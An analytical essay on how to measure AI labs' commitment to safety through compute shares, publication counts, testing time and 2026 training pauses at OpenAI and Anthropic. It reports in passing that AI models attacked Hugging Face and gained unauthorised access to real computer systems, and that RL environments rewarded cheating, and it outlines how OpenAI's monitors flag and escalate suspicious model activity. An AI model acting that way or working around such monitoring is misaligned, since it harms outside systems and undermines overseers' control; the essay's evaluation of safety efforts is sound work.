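|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The estimates are rough, especially for MiniMax, where one video model makes up about 40% of the training cost and could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. But final training was a minority of R&D compute at all three companies. Safety research would mostly fall under the rest, which was about $4.5 billion at OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu don't break that amount down by purpose.

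The New Yorker put the potential value of the original pledge at more than $1 billion, about twice what OpenAI spent in 2024 on the final training of all the models it released. Spread evenly over four years, $1 billion would be $250 million a year, or 5% of the company's R&D compute spending in 2024. Executives who were short of chips could reasonably have found this expensive, but they could have estimated the cost before making the promise.

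The team reportedly received 1–2% of OpenAI's total compute, including what was used to serve customers. If serving customers took half of the total, the team had 2–4% of R&D compute, still far below 20%.

Safety's share of compute also depends on how different chips are counted. Suppose a lab assigns 20% of its chips to safety, but they are older models that run at a third of the speed of the rest. Safety then has only 7.7% of the lab's computing power. If most of the Superalignment team's compute really was on OpenAI's worst chips, a share based on the number of chips would overstate the team's computing power.

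A promised share for safety also doesn't specify which other use of compute will be cut. The lab in Gan's model starts with 5% of its compute for safety, 45% for customers and 50% for capabilities research. It could raise safety's share to 20% by cutting the customers' share to 30% or the capabilities research share to 35%. Safety would get 29% of R&D compute in the first case and 36% in the second. Only the second slows capabilities research, so it is better evidence that a lab is putting safety ahead of capabilities.

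Taking compute for safety from capabilities research isn't necessarily better than taking it from customers. Gan compares the two sources by how much service customers lose. Cutting capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but the lab also spends longer at each level of danger and customers wait longer for better models. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking compute only from customers, and more of it early on, reduces the chance to 51%. No rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research reduced it by more than one further percentage point. The 75% is an assumption, so the comparison between rules is more informative than the probabilities.

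### Whether safety research needs less compute

A lab could defend a low compute share by arguing that safety research needs less compute than capabilities research, which is partly true. Denain and Wu point out that frontier companies have many plausible research directions and must spend heavily on experiments to learn which ones work at scale. Safety researchers can often use a model the lab has already trained. Looking for deception inside it, or testing whether it can help with a cyberattack, requires running the model many times but not training a new one. Some safety work, such as deciding which dangers to test for, requires hardly any compute.

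A lab that devotes a smaller share of its compute than of its staff to safety is not necessarily neglecting safety. If safety researchers are 10% of research staff and use 6% of R&D compute, each uses on average a little over half as much as a capabilities researcher, possibly because safety work needs less compute.

Large training runs explain only a small part of the gap. In 2024, final training runs used 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute. If safety gets 6% of a lab's R&D compute, excluding final runs of that size from the total raises safety's share to only 6.6%. If final runs use 22.6%, as at MiniMax, excluding them raises it to 7.8%. Most of the gap must come from experiments and other research, where managers have more freedom to choose between projects.

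The defence fails when safety research depends on large amounts of compute, as the Superalignment plan did. Researchers have to apply an alignment method to a larger model to find out whether it still works there, and comparing several versions may mean training several models. Experiments on small models need less compute, but their results may not hold for the systems that people worry about most. The defence also weakens once AI agents do much of the research, because a team with little compute then has, in effect, few researchers.

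A lab also can't easily claim that a team doesn't need more compute while refusing its requests. Kahn's sources described repeated refusals, which suggests that the Superalignment team had experiments ready to run. Most research teams want more compute than they get, so the refusals would be stronger evidence of low priority if managers had approved a larger share of requests from capabilities teams. Labs could publish the percentage of compute requests they grant to each kind of team. A lab that gave safety 3% of its compute and granted nearly every safety request could defend its allocation more easily than one that gave safety 6% and refused half.

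The lower compute needs of safety research can explain why its share of compute is low, but not necessarily why that share would fall. If safety experiments use a tenth as much compute as capabilities experiments and both requirements grow at the same rate, safety's share should stay the same. To explain a fall from 6% to 1%, a lab would have to show that safety experiments had come to need less compute relative to capabilities experiments, or that it had run out of useful safety experiments.

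### Anthropic's 6%

One other frontier lab, Anthropic, has now stated a compute share for safety. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which it published in September 2026, covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July, and AI-driven research and development took about 12%. The two shares may overlap, since AI agents can also work on safety.

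This figure is much more useful than a list of safety teams because it has a stated total and a date. It is well below the one-third standard, which would require more than five times as much compute. The share of Anthropic's total compute would be even lower, probably between 3% and 6%, because R&D uses more than half, but not all, of that total.

Anthropic spent at least $4.4 billion on R&D compute in the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical and both figures define R&D in the same way, the 6% that went to safety cost at least $260 million. OpenAI's 2023 pledge, at $1 billion over four years, averages $125 million every six months. That sounded extraordinary in 2023, but the industry has grown so fast that it is now less than half of Anthropic's estimated spending on safety compute.

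A single week can be misleading, though. If Anthropic had started a large training run that raised its other R&D compute by half, the safety share would have fallen from 6% to about 4% without any cut to safety compute. And if the figure covers security and policy, as Anthropic's safety roadmap does, technical safety research got less than 6%. Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements, with access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have.

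OpenAI gave another 20% figure in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026), monitoring certain models takes 20% as much compute as running them. This figure is unrelated to the Superalignment pledge.

### Writing a pledge that outsiders could check

People are again asking labs to promise a share of their compute to safety. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that each lab commit a quarter of its compute once its models score 205 on the ECI, an index of AI capabilities. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model at the time of the Binance hack in 2026, scored 169. The 25% figure comes from a loose comparison with the cost of safety in nuclear plants, and ptd admits that it is too low for the danger expected at that level. Tying the promise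 to capabilities would still fix one fault of OpenAI's pledge, which had a deadline but no schedule for delivering the compute.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a detailed method for checking such promises. Each company would keep a database of everything it runs, recording the type of chip, the hours used and the kind of work. The company would adjust for the speed of different chips, sort the work into capabilities and everything else, and publish the totals. If OpenAI had kept such records in 2023, the Superalignment team could have shown how much compute it received and how old the chips were.

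Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough to check the change they mainly care about, which in their example is a cut in capabilities research from 66% of a lab's compute to 20%. It might not be accurate enough to check a small safety share. If the error is six percentage points, it is as large as the whole share Anthropic reported.

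## Counting safety publications

Staff and compute figures depend mostly on what labs choose to disclose, but anyone can count published papers. Several people have estimated safety's share, with results ranging from about 2% of all AI research to about 17% of generative AI papers by five large companies. Much of the difference comes from which papers they collected and how they decided whether a paper was about safety. All the counts miss unpublished research, which is probably their biggest weakness as a guide to how labs divide their effort.

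### Safety papers from three labs

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Each paper had to meet the narrow definition of safety and either appear on one of the companies' websites or have a first author who worked at one of them. The researchers searched the websites by hand and used a program to search the preprint server arXiv for titles with safety-related terms. They read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it to a single category, using a language model as a check.

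Besides the 50 papers on human feedback and interpretability, ten are about robustness, which means keeping models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs, and nine are about safety evaluations. Only one is about "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately misalign to test safety techniques. The researchers found no papers on control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it is misaligned.

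Labs may be working on a topic even if they publish few papers about it. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished, because a paper about a model's defences could help people attack it. They also point out that some safety research makes models more useful, so publishing it could help competitors.

The list can't be used to calculate what share of the companies' papers are about safety, because it doesn't include their other papers. Eighty safety papers would be 40% of 200 papers but 4% of 2,000. The researchers wanted to help funders find neglected topics, which didn't require a total.

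Their search also missed some safety papers. An error in their code excluded relevant papers from the first version, and they corrected it in September 2024. A reader familiar with Google DeepMind's interpretability research then said the list still left out about half of that work. One of the researchers replied that most of the missing papers had no search term in the title and no link on the company's website, and that adding them by hand would treat the companies inconsistently.

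The same rule raised Anthropic's count because its website described some short research updates as papers. Delaney and colleagues attribute 12 interpretability papers to Anthropic, about two-thirds of the category. Part of that lead may come from how the companies label and list their work.

### Safety's share of generative AI papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted other papers as well as safety papers. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. They found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model" and "transformer". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic and left out work that companies publish only on their own websites, so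 the researchers added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's sites.

A keyword filter first selected papers with at least one of 23 terms in the title or abstract, such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "evaluation". This removed about half of the papers. A language model then judged whether the remaining papers were about safety or reliability, and 1,178 passed. The definition is broad, covering harm and unreliability both before and after a model's release.

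Safety and reliability made up 383 of the companies' 2,540 papers (15.1%) and 795 of the universities' 6,899 (11.5%). The published table labels the companies' other 2,157 papers "All Generative AI", so readers could easily mistake that number for the total and overstate the companies' safety share as 17.8%.

Strauss and colleagues also weighted the papers by authorship. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. On this basis, the companies' safety share was 16.7% (255 of 1,527) and the universities' was 12.2%. Weighting raises the companies' share because their staff made up a larger fraction of the authors on their safety papers than on their other papers.

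These figures suggest that the companies publish a slightly larger proportion of safety research than leading universities do. But they are weak evidence about any single lab, because Google DeepMind and Microsoft wrote 88% of the companies' papers.

| Company | Generative AI papers, weighted by authorship | Citations per paper | All citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 | 69,453 |
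| Microsoft | 369 | 32 | 11,973 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 | 8,127 |

Even if every Anthropic paper were about safety, Anthropic would account for only 4 of the companies' 17 percentage points. The researchers counted all research posts from Anthropic and OpenAI as generative AI research, but counted papers from the other three companies only if they matched the search terms. Meta's total is probably too low because the researchers didn't collect papers from its website.

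In Strauss and colleagues' comparison of safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities, but only Google DeepMind ranks ahead of the universities in number of papers.

The companies' safety papers are mostly about alignment and testing, while universities do most of the work on ethics and bias. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers cover areas such as misinformation, persuasion, and medical or financial use. Strauss and colleagues see this as a serious gap and think companies have little reason to publish research on harm from their own products. People concerned mainly with catastrophic risks might be less troubled, since alignment is one of the topics they most want labs to study.

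### Safety in AI research as a whole

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, provides a wider baseline. It estimates that researchers worldwide released about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. That is within the 1–3% range that Bengio and colleagues cite. Safety research grew by 312% over that period, but its share remained small because other AI research was growing too.

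ETO counts research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes work on bias, explainability and robustness, but not most research on privacy. Staff first labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then used keywords and other clues to label many more automatically, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its collection.

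ETO warns that the classifier sometimes wrongly marks articles as safety research. Such errors matter a lot when the true share is small. If the classifier mislabelled only 1% of articles on other topics, those mistakes would make up about half of the 2% it marked as safety research.

The baseline also covers a very different kind of research from most work at frontier labs. In ETO's newer data, for 2019 to 2024, the ten companies with the most safety articles include IBM, with 241, and the engineering company Robert Bosch, with 93, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Because the samples and definitions differ so much, ETO's 2% and the 15% that Strauss and colleagues found don't show that the big AI companies care seven times as much about safety as other researchers.

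A 2026 count shows much faster growth in a more narrowly defined field. It used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model classified each paper as safety, reliability, fairness or general capabilities, based on its title and abstract. Work on factual errors and bias therefore mostly fell outside the safety category, although many ETO safety articles deal with these topics.

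| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Most of this growth came from outside the frontier labs. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 107 have authors from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. Together these are at most 10% of the total, since some papers may have authors from more than one of these labs. The labs also led only some of these papers. Google DeepMind, for example, led 42 of its 107. The rising share is therefore weak evidence that the labs changed their priorities. The count also leaves out workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears.

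*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study from November, uses a larger sample of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. It tracks safety separately from ethics and from research on race, by conference and by year. The breakdown by conference is useful because 76.5% of the papers came from machine-learning conferences and only 2.5% from ethics conferences, so a single share for the whole sample would mostly describe machine learning.

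### Finke's comparison of the labs

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, published in January 2026, compares the share of research devoted to safety at three labs. It covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023.

Finke used a Gemini language model to estimate, from each publication's title, the probability that it was about safety, capabilities or something else. A publication counted as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one. Rounding discards some information. If the model gave each of ten titles a 40% chance of being about safety, one would expect about four safety publications, but the count would be zero. Titles can also be misleading, and the model's input didn't include the abstracts.

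Finke then estimated how each company's safety share had changed over time. The regression treats each publication as a yes-or-no outcome and fits a trend made of joined segments, so the trend can change direction. The analysis includes 90% confidence intervals, which show how much the estimates might vary by chance.

The estimated share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke called Anthropic's decline "very robust" and concluded that the company's reputation for safety came mostly from its work around 2023. Finke thought someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their recent output might rank them equally.

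The samples are too small for a precise ranking. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year, so with a share near 50%, the margin of error for a single year would be about 20 percentage points. For OpenAI, with about six posts a year, it would be 34 points. The regression reduces this uncertainty by combining neighbouring years, but Finke acknowledged that the intervals still overlapped or nearly overlapped. The intervals also don't account for missing posts or mistakes by the language model.

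A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program hadn't searched, and listed 15 examples. Most date from 2025, so leaving them out would make the recent safety share look too low. For example, if the sample had 30 Anthropic posts for the latest year, ten of them about safety, adding 12 alignment posts would raise that year's safety share from 33% to 52%. Finke accepted the criticism, said a second version would be needed, and released the model's classifications so that others could check them.

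Another reader objected to the comparison with Google DeepMind because it publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its main language models. If a lab publishes 15 papers on safety, 25 on language models and 60 on other science, its safety share is 15%, or 37.5% without the other science papers. The second figure is more relevant to whether safety is keeping pace with the lab's most powerful models.

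Finke asked whether removing unrelated research would solve the problem, and expected successful capabilities research to appear in public after about six months. The reader thought answering the question required private data, because labs rarely publish research that improves their best models. The reader has the better argument, because removing the science papers would make the labs easier to compare, but the count would still miss capabilities research they never published.

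Finke had already warned that a post on a company's front page isn't equivalent to an entry in a paper index, and that OpenAI seemed more selective than Anthropic about what it posted. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) reports that 17.2% of 180 OpenAI research publications contained "ethics" or a related word, compared with 3.8% of its web articles, where it tended to write about safety instead. A count of titles on a company's blog may therefore partly measure how the company describes its work to the public.

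Finke considered the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index a much better version of the exercise. The index has 37 indicators, one of which is technical safety research.

### How secrecy raises the apparent safety share

Even a complete and correctly sorted list of papers could badly misrepresent a lab's research, because labs are more willing to publish some kinds of work than others. For example, a lab might have 100 research projects, ten of them on safety. If it publishes half of its safety projects and a tenth of the rest, it produces five safety papers and nine others, so safety makes up 36% of its papers but only 10% of its projects.

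The general formula is

apparent share = s × p ÷ (s × p + (1 − s) × q)

where s is the true safety share of projects, p is the fraction of safety projects that the lab publishes, and q is the fraction of other projects that it publishes. The distortion depends on the ratio of p to q. In the example, safety projects are five times as likely to be published, so the ratio of safety papers to other papers is five times the ratio of safety projects to other projects.

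The table keeps the same ten safety projects and five safety papers but changes how much of its other work the lab publishes.

| Other projects published | Safety papers | Other papers | Apparent safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| 25% | 5 | 22.5 | 18% |
| 10% | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| 5% | 5 | 4.5 | 53% |
| 1% | 5 | 0.9 | 85% |

A lab can appear to care more about safety by publishing less of its capabilities work. Safety's share of the lab's papers can rise even while its share of the lab's projects falls. Suppose a lab always publishes half of its safety projects. If safety drops from 10% to 5% of the lab's projects, and the lab cuts publication of its other work from 10% to 2%, safety rises from 36% to 57% of its papers.

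The same effect can also make safety's share appear to fall. If the lab keeps safety at 10% of its projects but doubles publication of its other work from 10% to 20%, safety falls from 36% to 22% of its papers. This could explain some of Anthropic's apparent decline. Finke suggested that Anthropic's safety share might not have changed, and that the people working on products such as its coding tool Claude Code had just become more vocal.

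Some evidence suggests that publication habits have changed. Strauss and colleagues found signs that published generative AI research fell broadly between 2023 and 2024, and especially steeply at Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report that the lab had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and wanted its teams to keep contributing to the wider research community.

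An embargo on capabilities papers would temporarily raise the apparent safety share, because those from the last six months would be missing from the total. This might have contributed to the slight rise Finke found at Google DeepMind. But the new rules may also have held back safety research. According to Nolan, they made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products, which could include tests showing that a model is easy to misuse. Safety researchers at the lab had also told Finke that permission to publish was getting harder to obtain.

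If a lab publishes less of both its safety research and its other research, safety's apparent share can rise or fall. In the original example, cutting publication of safety projects from 50% to 20% and of other projects from 10% to 5% lowers safety's share of papers from 36% to 31%, even though safety is still 10% of the lab's research. Knowing that a lab has become more secretive isn't enough to correct its figures, because the correction depends on which work it hides.

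Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how large the distortion might be. Safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute in the July week it reported, while the Alignment team accounts for 23% of its research teams' posts, or 39% together with Interpretability. If safety also made up 6% of Anthropic's projects, a safety project would have to be about five times as likely as any other project to produce a post for safety's share of posts to reach 23%, and ten times as likely for it to reach 39%. The real difference is probably smaller, since safety projects tend to need less compute and the posts cover a longer period.

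Labs disclose much more about how well their models perform than about how they achieve that performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that almost all leading developers publish results on capabilities benchmarks but that few results are available on responsible AI benchmarks. A count based on model announcements might therefore understate safety work, while a count of research papers overstates it.

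A lab could fix much of the problem without revealing any secret methods by publishing how many safety projects and how many other research projects it completed each year, including those it kept private. Outsiders could then calculate the safety share of projects directly, though they would still have to trust the lab's classification.

### Weighting papers by authors, citations or compute

In a simple tally, a short paper by two people counts as much as a major project by fifty. Weighting papers could correct this, but each method has its own problems.

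There are two ways to weight papers by authorship. The fractional method, used by Strauss and colleagues, divides one unit of credit among a paper's authors. It stops a lab from getting full credit for a paper that one employee wrote with nine university researchers, but a project by fifty employees still counts as one paper. Weighting each paper by its number of authors at the lab, which is closer to what Finke suggested for a future version, would better reflect effort. Neither method accounts for how long each person worked, so someone who spent a year on the experiments gets the same credit as someone who gave advice for an afternoon.

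Counting citations instead of articles gives more weight to influential research. The average safety article in ETO's data has 28 citations, versus 16 for the average AI article, so safety makes up 2% of articles but receives about 3.5% of citations. But citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, not how much it reduces risk or what it cost to produce. They also take years to build up, so they are a poor way to detect a recent change in a lab's priorities.

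A single paper can also change the result substantially. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit the 13,000 citations of OpenAI's main 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback. Adding them would increase OpenAI's total by 73%, from 17,709 to 30,709. If half of the original citations were for safety research, counting the missing paper as safety would raise OpenAI's safety share to 71%, while counting it as capabilities would lower the share to 29%. Researchers disagree about which category human feedback belongs in, so a more complete citation count wouldn't settle what OpenAI's safety share is.

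Compute would be a better measure of what a lab gave up to do the research. This is becoming more important as AI makes some papers very cheap to produce. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten solutions from an internal model, found with compute that would cost customers roughly $2,000 in total. If a lab had 59 publications, 20 of them about safety, adding ten such papers would lower its safety share from 34% to 29%. Weighting publications by compute would almost eliminate this drop.

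Labs rarely say how much compute a paper required, which makes it hard to weight papers by compute. Research that used little compute can still be important, since a small experiment may reveal a dangerous flaw in a model, and using more compute doesn't guarantee a finding. Weighting by compute would also favour capabilities research, which tends to need more of it.

None of these weights removes publication bias, because they apply only to published papers. In the earlier example of a lab with ten safety projects and 90 others, if each safety project takes two person-years and each of the others takes six, safety's true share of effort is 20 ÷ 560, or 3.6%. Among the 14 published papers, the weighted share is 10 ÷ 64, or 16%. This is closer to the truth than the unweighted 36%, but it is still more than four times the true figure.

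Another option is to judge the quality of each paper. Someone who compiled a list of labs' safety papers from 2023 and 2024 planned to ask safety researchers to score them, so that the labs' output could be compared by value, but dropped the plan for the time being because they expected it to be too hard to find willing scorers.

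## Time, delays and running costs accepted for safety

A lab can employ a large safety team and publish its papers without ever letting safety delay a product, so what the lab gives up for safety is a separate kind of evidence. A lab that holds back a finished model for safety reasons, or monitors its models with compute it could have used for training, has put safety ahead of something else it wanted.

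### What counts as a cost

Measuring what a lab gave up for a safety measure means comparing what it did with what it would probably have done otherwise. For example, if a lab announces a six-week delay for safety but needed four of those weeks anyway, to fix bugs or find enough chips to serve customers, safety accounts for only two weeks of the delay.

Outsiders usually see only the six weeks, because the original schedule and the other causes of delay are in internal documents. A lab has an obvious reason to blame safety for a delay that was partly due to something less admirable. Outsiders can also underestimate the time a lab spends on safety, because it may test a model for an extra month without announcing it.

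The commercial effect of a delay can be hard to estimate, even when the delay is well known. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Claude came out in March 2023, so without the delay it might have been released a couple of months before ChatGPT. That could have made Anthropic the world's most famous AI company, or the public might have ignored a chatbot from a little-known firm.

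### Testing time

Of the sacrifices labs make for safety, outsiders have tracked testing time the longest. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

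Automation is a fair justification for shorter testing when the tests consist of thousands of set questions, but a weaker one when a biologist spends weeks trying to get dangerous help from a model. GPT-4's six months of testing is also a demanding baseline, because labs released models much less often then. Anthropic released new Claude models in September, October and November 2026, and a six-month test of each would have ended long after its successor was ready. Six months of testing would be a much greater sacrifice for a lab today than it was in 2023.

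Most later figures are for outside testers. In Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access it had given an outside evaluator before a release was between two and three weeks. Other evaluators may have had much less. Evaluators also got versions of the model without safety filters, which let them test the model's capabilities rather than the filters.

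Anthropic has also given outside testers little time before launch. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, got Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch in September 2025, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. It had eight days with Opus 4.5 that November and three working days with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the institute could presumably reuse some of its tests. Still, such short testing may not delay a launch at all, since the lab can prepare for it while the testers work.

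Outside testers are also in a weak position to ask for more time. One person interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes a September 2026 case in which the UK institute got no access before release. Some people thought Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration, but the company had not publicly explained the decision.

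Anthropic has since tried a different arrangement. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators who are there all year can examine a model during training, so the number of days before launch would matter less than whether Anthropic delays a model when they object.

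### The pauses of August 2026

OpenAI's best-documented slowdown followed two events in 2026. In July, its models attacked Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in its safety framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the company's response to the breach. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let jobs resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. As of 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no restart date, and many jobs involving Astra were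 waiting for more secure systems. Safety and alignment jobs had priority.

Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI said the new security came at "great cost", and outside experts told Fortune that investigating the breach probably took $4–15 million of compute. Even $15 million is only 0.3% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, so most of the cost must have come from engineers' time and delayed research.

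It is unclear how much research OpenAI lost. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Researchers may have turned to smaller experiments while the big runs were on hold, and some of those experiments may have been about safety. OpenAI also could hardly have carried on as normal after its models had attacked another company. Part of the pause was needed to repair its own security, which any company would have had to do.

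Staff retention may have been another motive. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models but argued that more researchers would have left without it.

Anthropic at first took a different position, saying on 14 August that its most capable models didn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. It argued that these safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might make a pause necessary.

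*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published two weeks later, disclosed that the company had also paused some training. After reporting on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks, and some were still out of use at the end of August. An environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring them, and a badly made one can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic also paused outside cyberattack tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own.

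So Anthropic was probably already pausing some training when it said it had no need to pause. Both can be true if Anthropic meant only that it didn't have to stop training its best models altogether. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) treats OpenAI and Anthropic as having done the same thing, but it is hard to tell which gave up more, because OpenAI gave a precise length for one pause, while Anthropic gave a vague length for a pause that covered only some environments.

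Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without slowing enough to lose customers. Both were preparing to go public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, instead of ad hoc decisions.

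### What the 20% overhead is a share of

OpenAI said in August that its new monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than updating it. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference because a model has to attempt each task before the training process can reward it.

The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, it covers all inference with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which review the whole sequence of actions. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is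 a false alarm.

The 20% overhead applies only to monitored inference, and OpenAI notes that it varies a lot between jobs. If monitored inference made up a quarter of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add 5% to the total. The Next Web reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for monitoring, so the company bears the cost itself.

The compute a lab uses for monitoring is a real sacrifice, but it isn't safety research. Monitoring can stop a model from attacking something without teaching anyone how to train a model that wouldn't try. The compute it needs also rises and falls with the amount of work monitored. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of R&D compute, of which 40 are monitored inference and 6 are safety research, and monitoring adds another 8. The table shows what happens if the lab doubles the monitored work and changes nothing else.

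| | Before monitoring | With monitoring | After doubling the monitored work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total R&D compute | 100 | 108 | 156 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Safety research | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Safety research as share of total | 6.0% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| Safety research and monitoring as share of total | 6.0% | 13.0% | 14.1% |

A lab that counted monitoring as safety compute could more than double its safety share without doing any more safety research. It could then raise the share again by training dangerous models faster. Monitoring costs are better reported separately, as an overhead of risky work.

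### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's latest delay is stronger evidence of priorities than either company's August pause, because no incident forced it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, the company's chief executive argued for slowing AI development and described steps Anthropic had taken alone. The main step was to postpone pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next frontier model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety and security haven't improved enough by then.

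Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Each week of delay also forgoes more progress when models are improving faster. METR, one of the outside evaluators, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now forgoes about as much progress as a twelve-week delay did then.

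The net delay will be shorter because smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Only Anthropic knows whether the run would have started in November. Investors don't seem to have minded, since the shares rose 15.9% that day, though other news may have contributed.

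Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. A lab gives up more by taking people from capabilities teams than by hiring the same number of new safety staff. In April, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. That move mostly held back product development rather than capabilities research, although some researchers also left pretraining and reinforcement learning temporarily.

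| Lab | What it paused or delayed | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month from April | Environments that rewarded cheating or were broken |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | The same |
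| Anthropic | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | Unauthorised access by Claude models |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | No specific incident |

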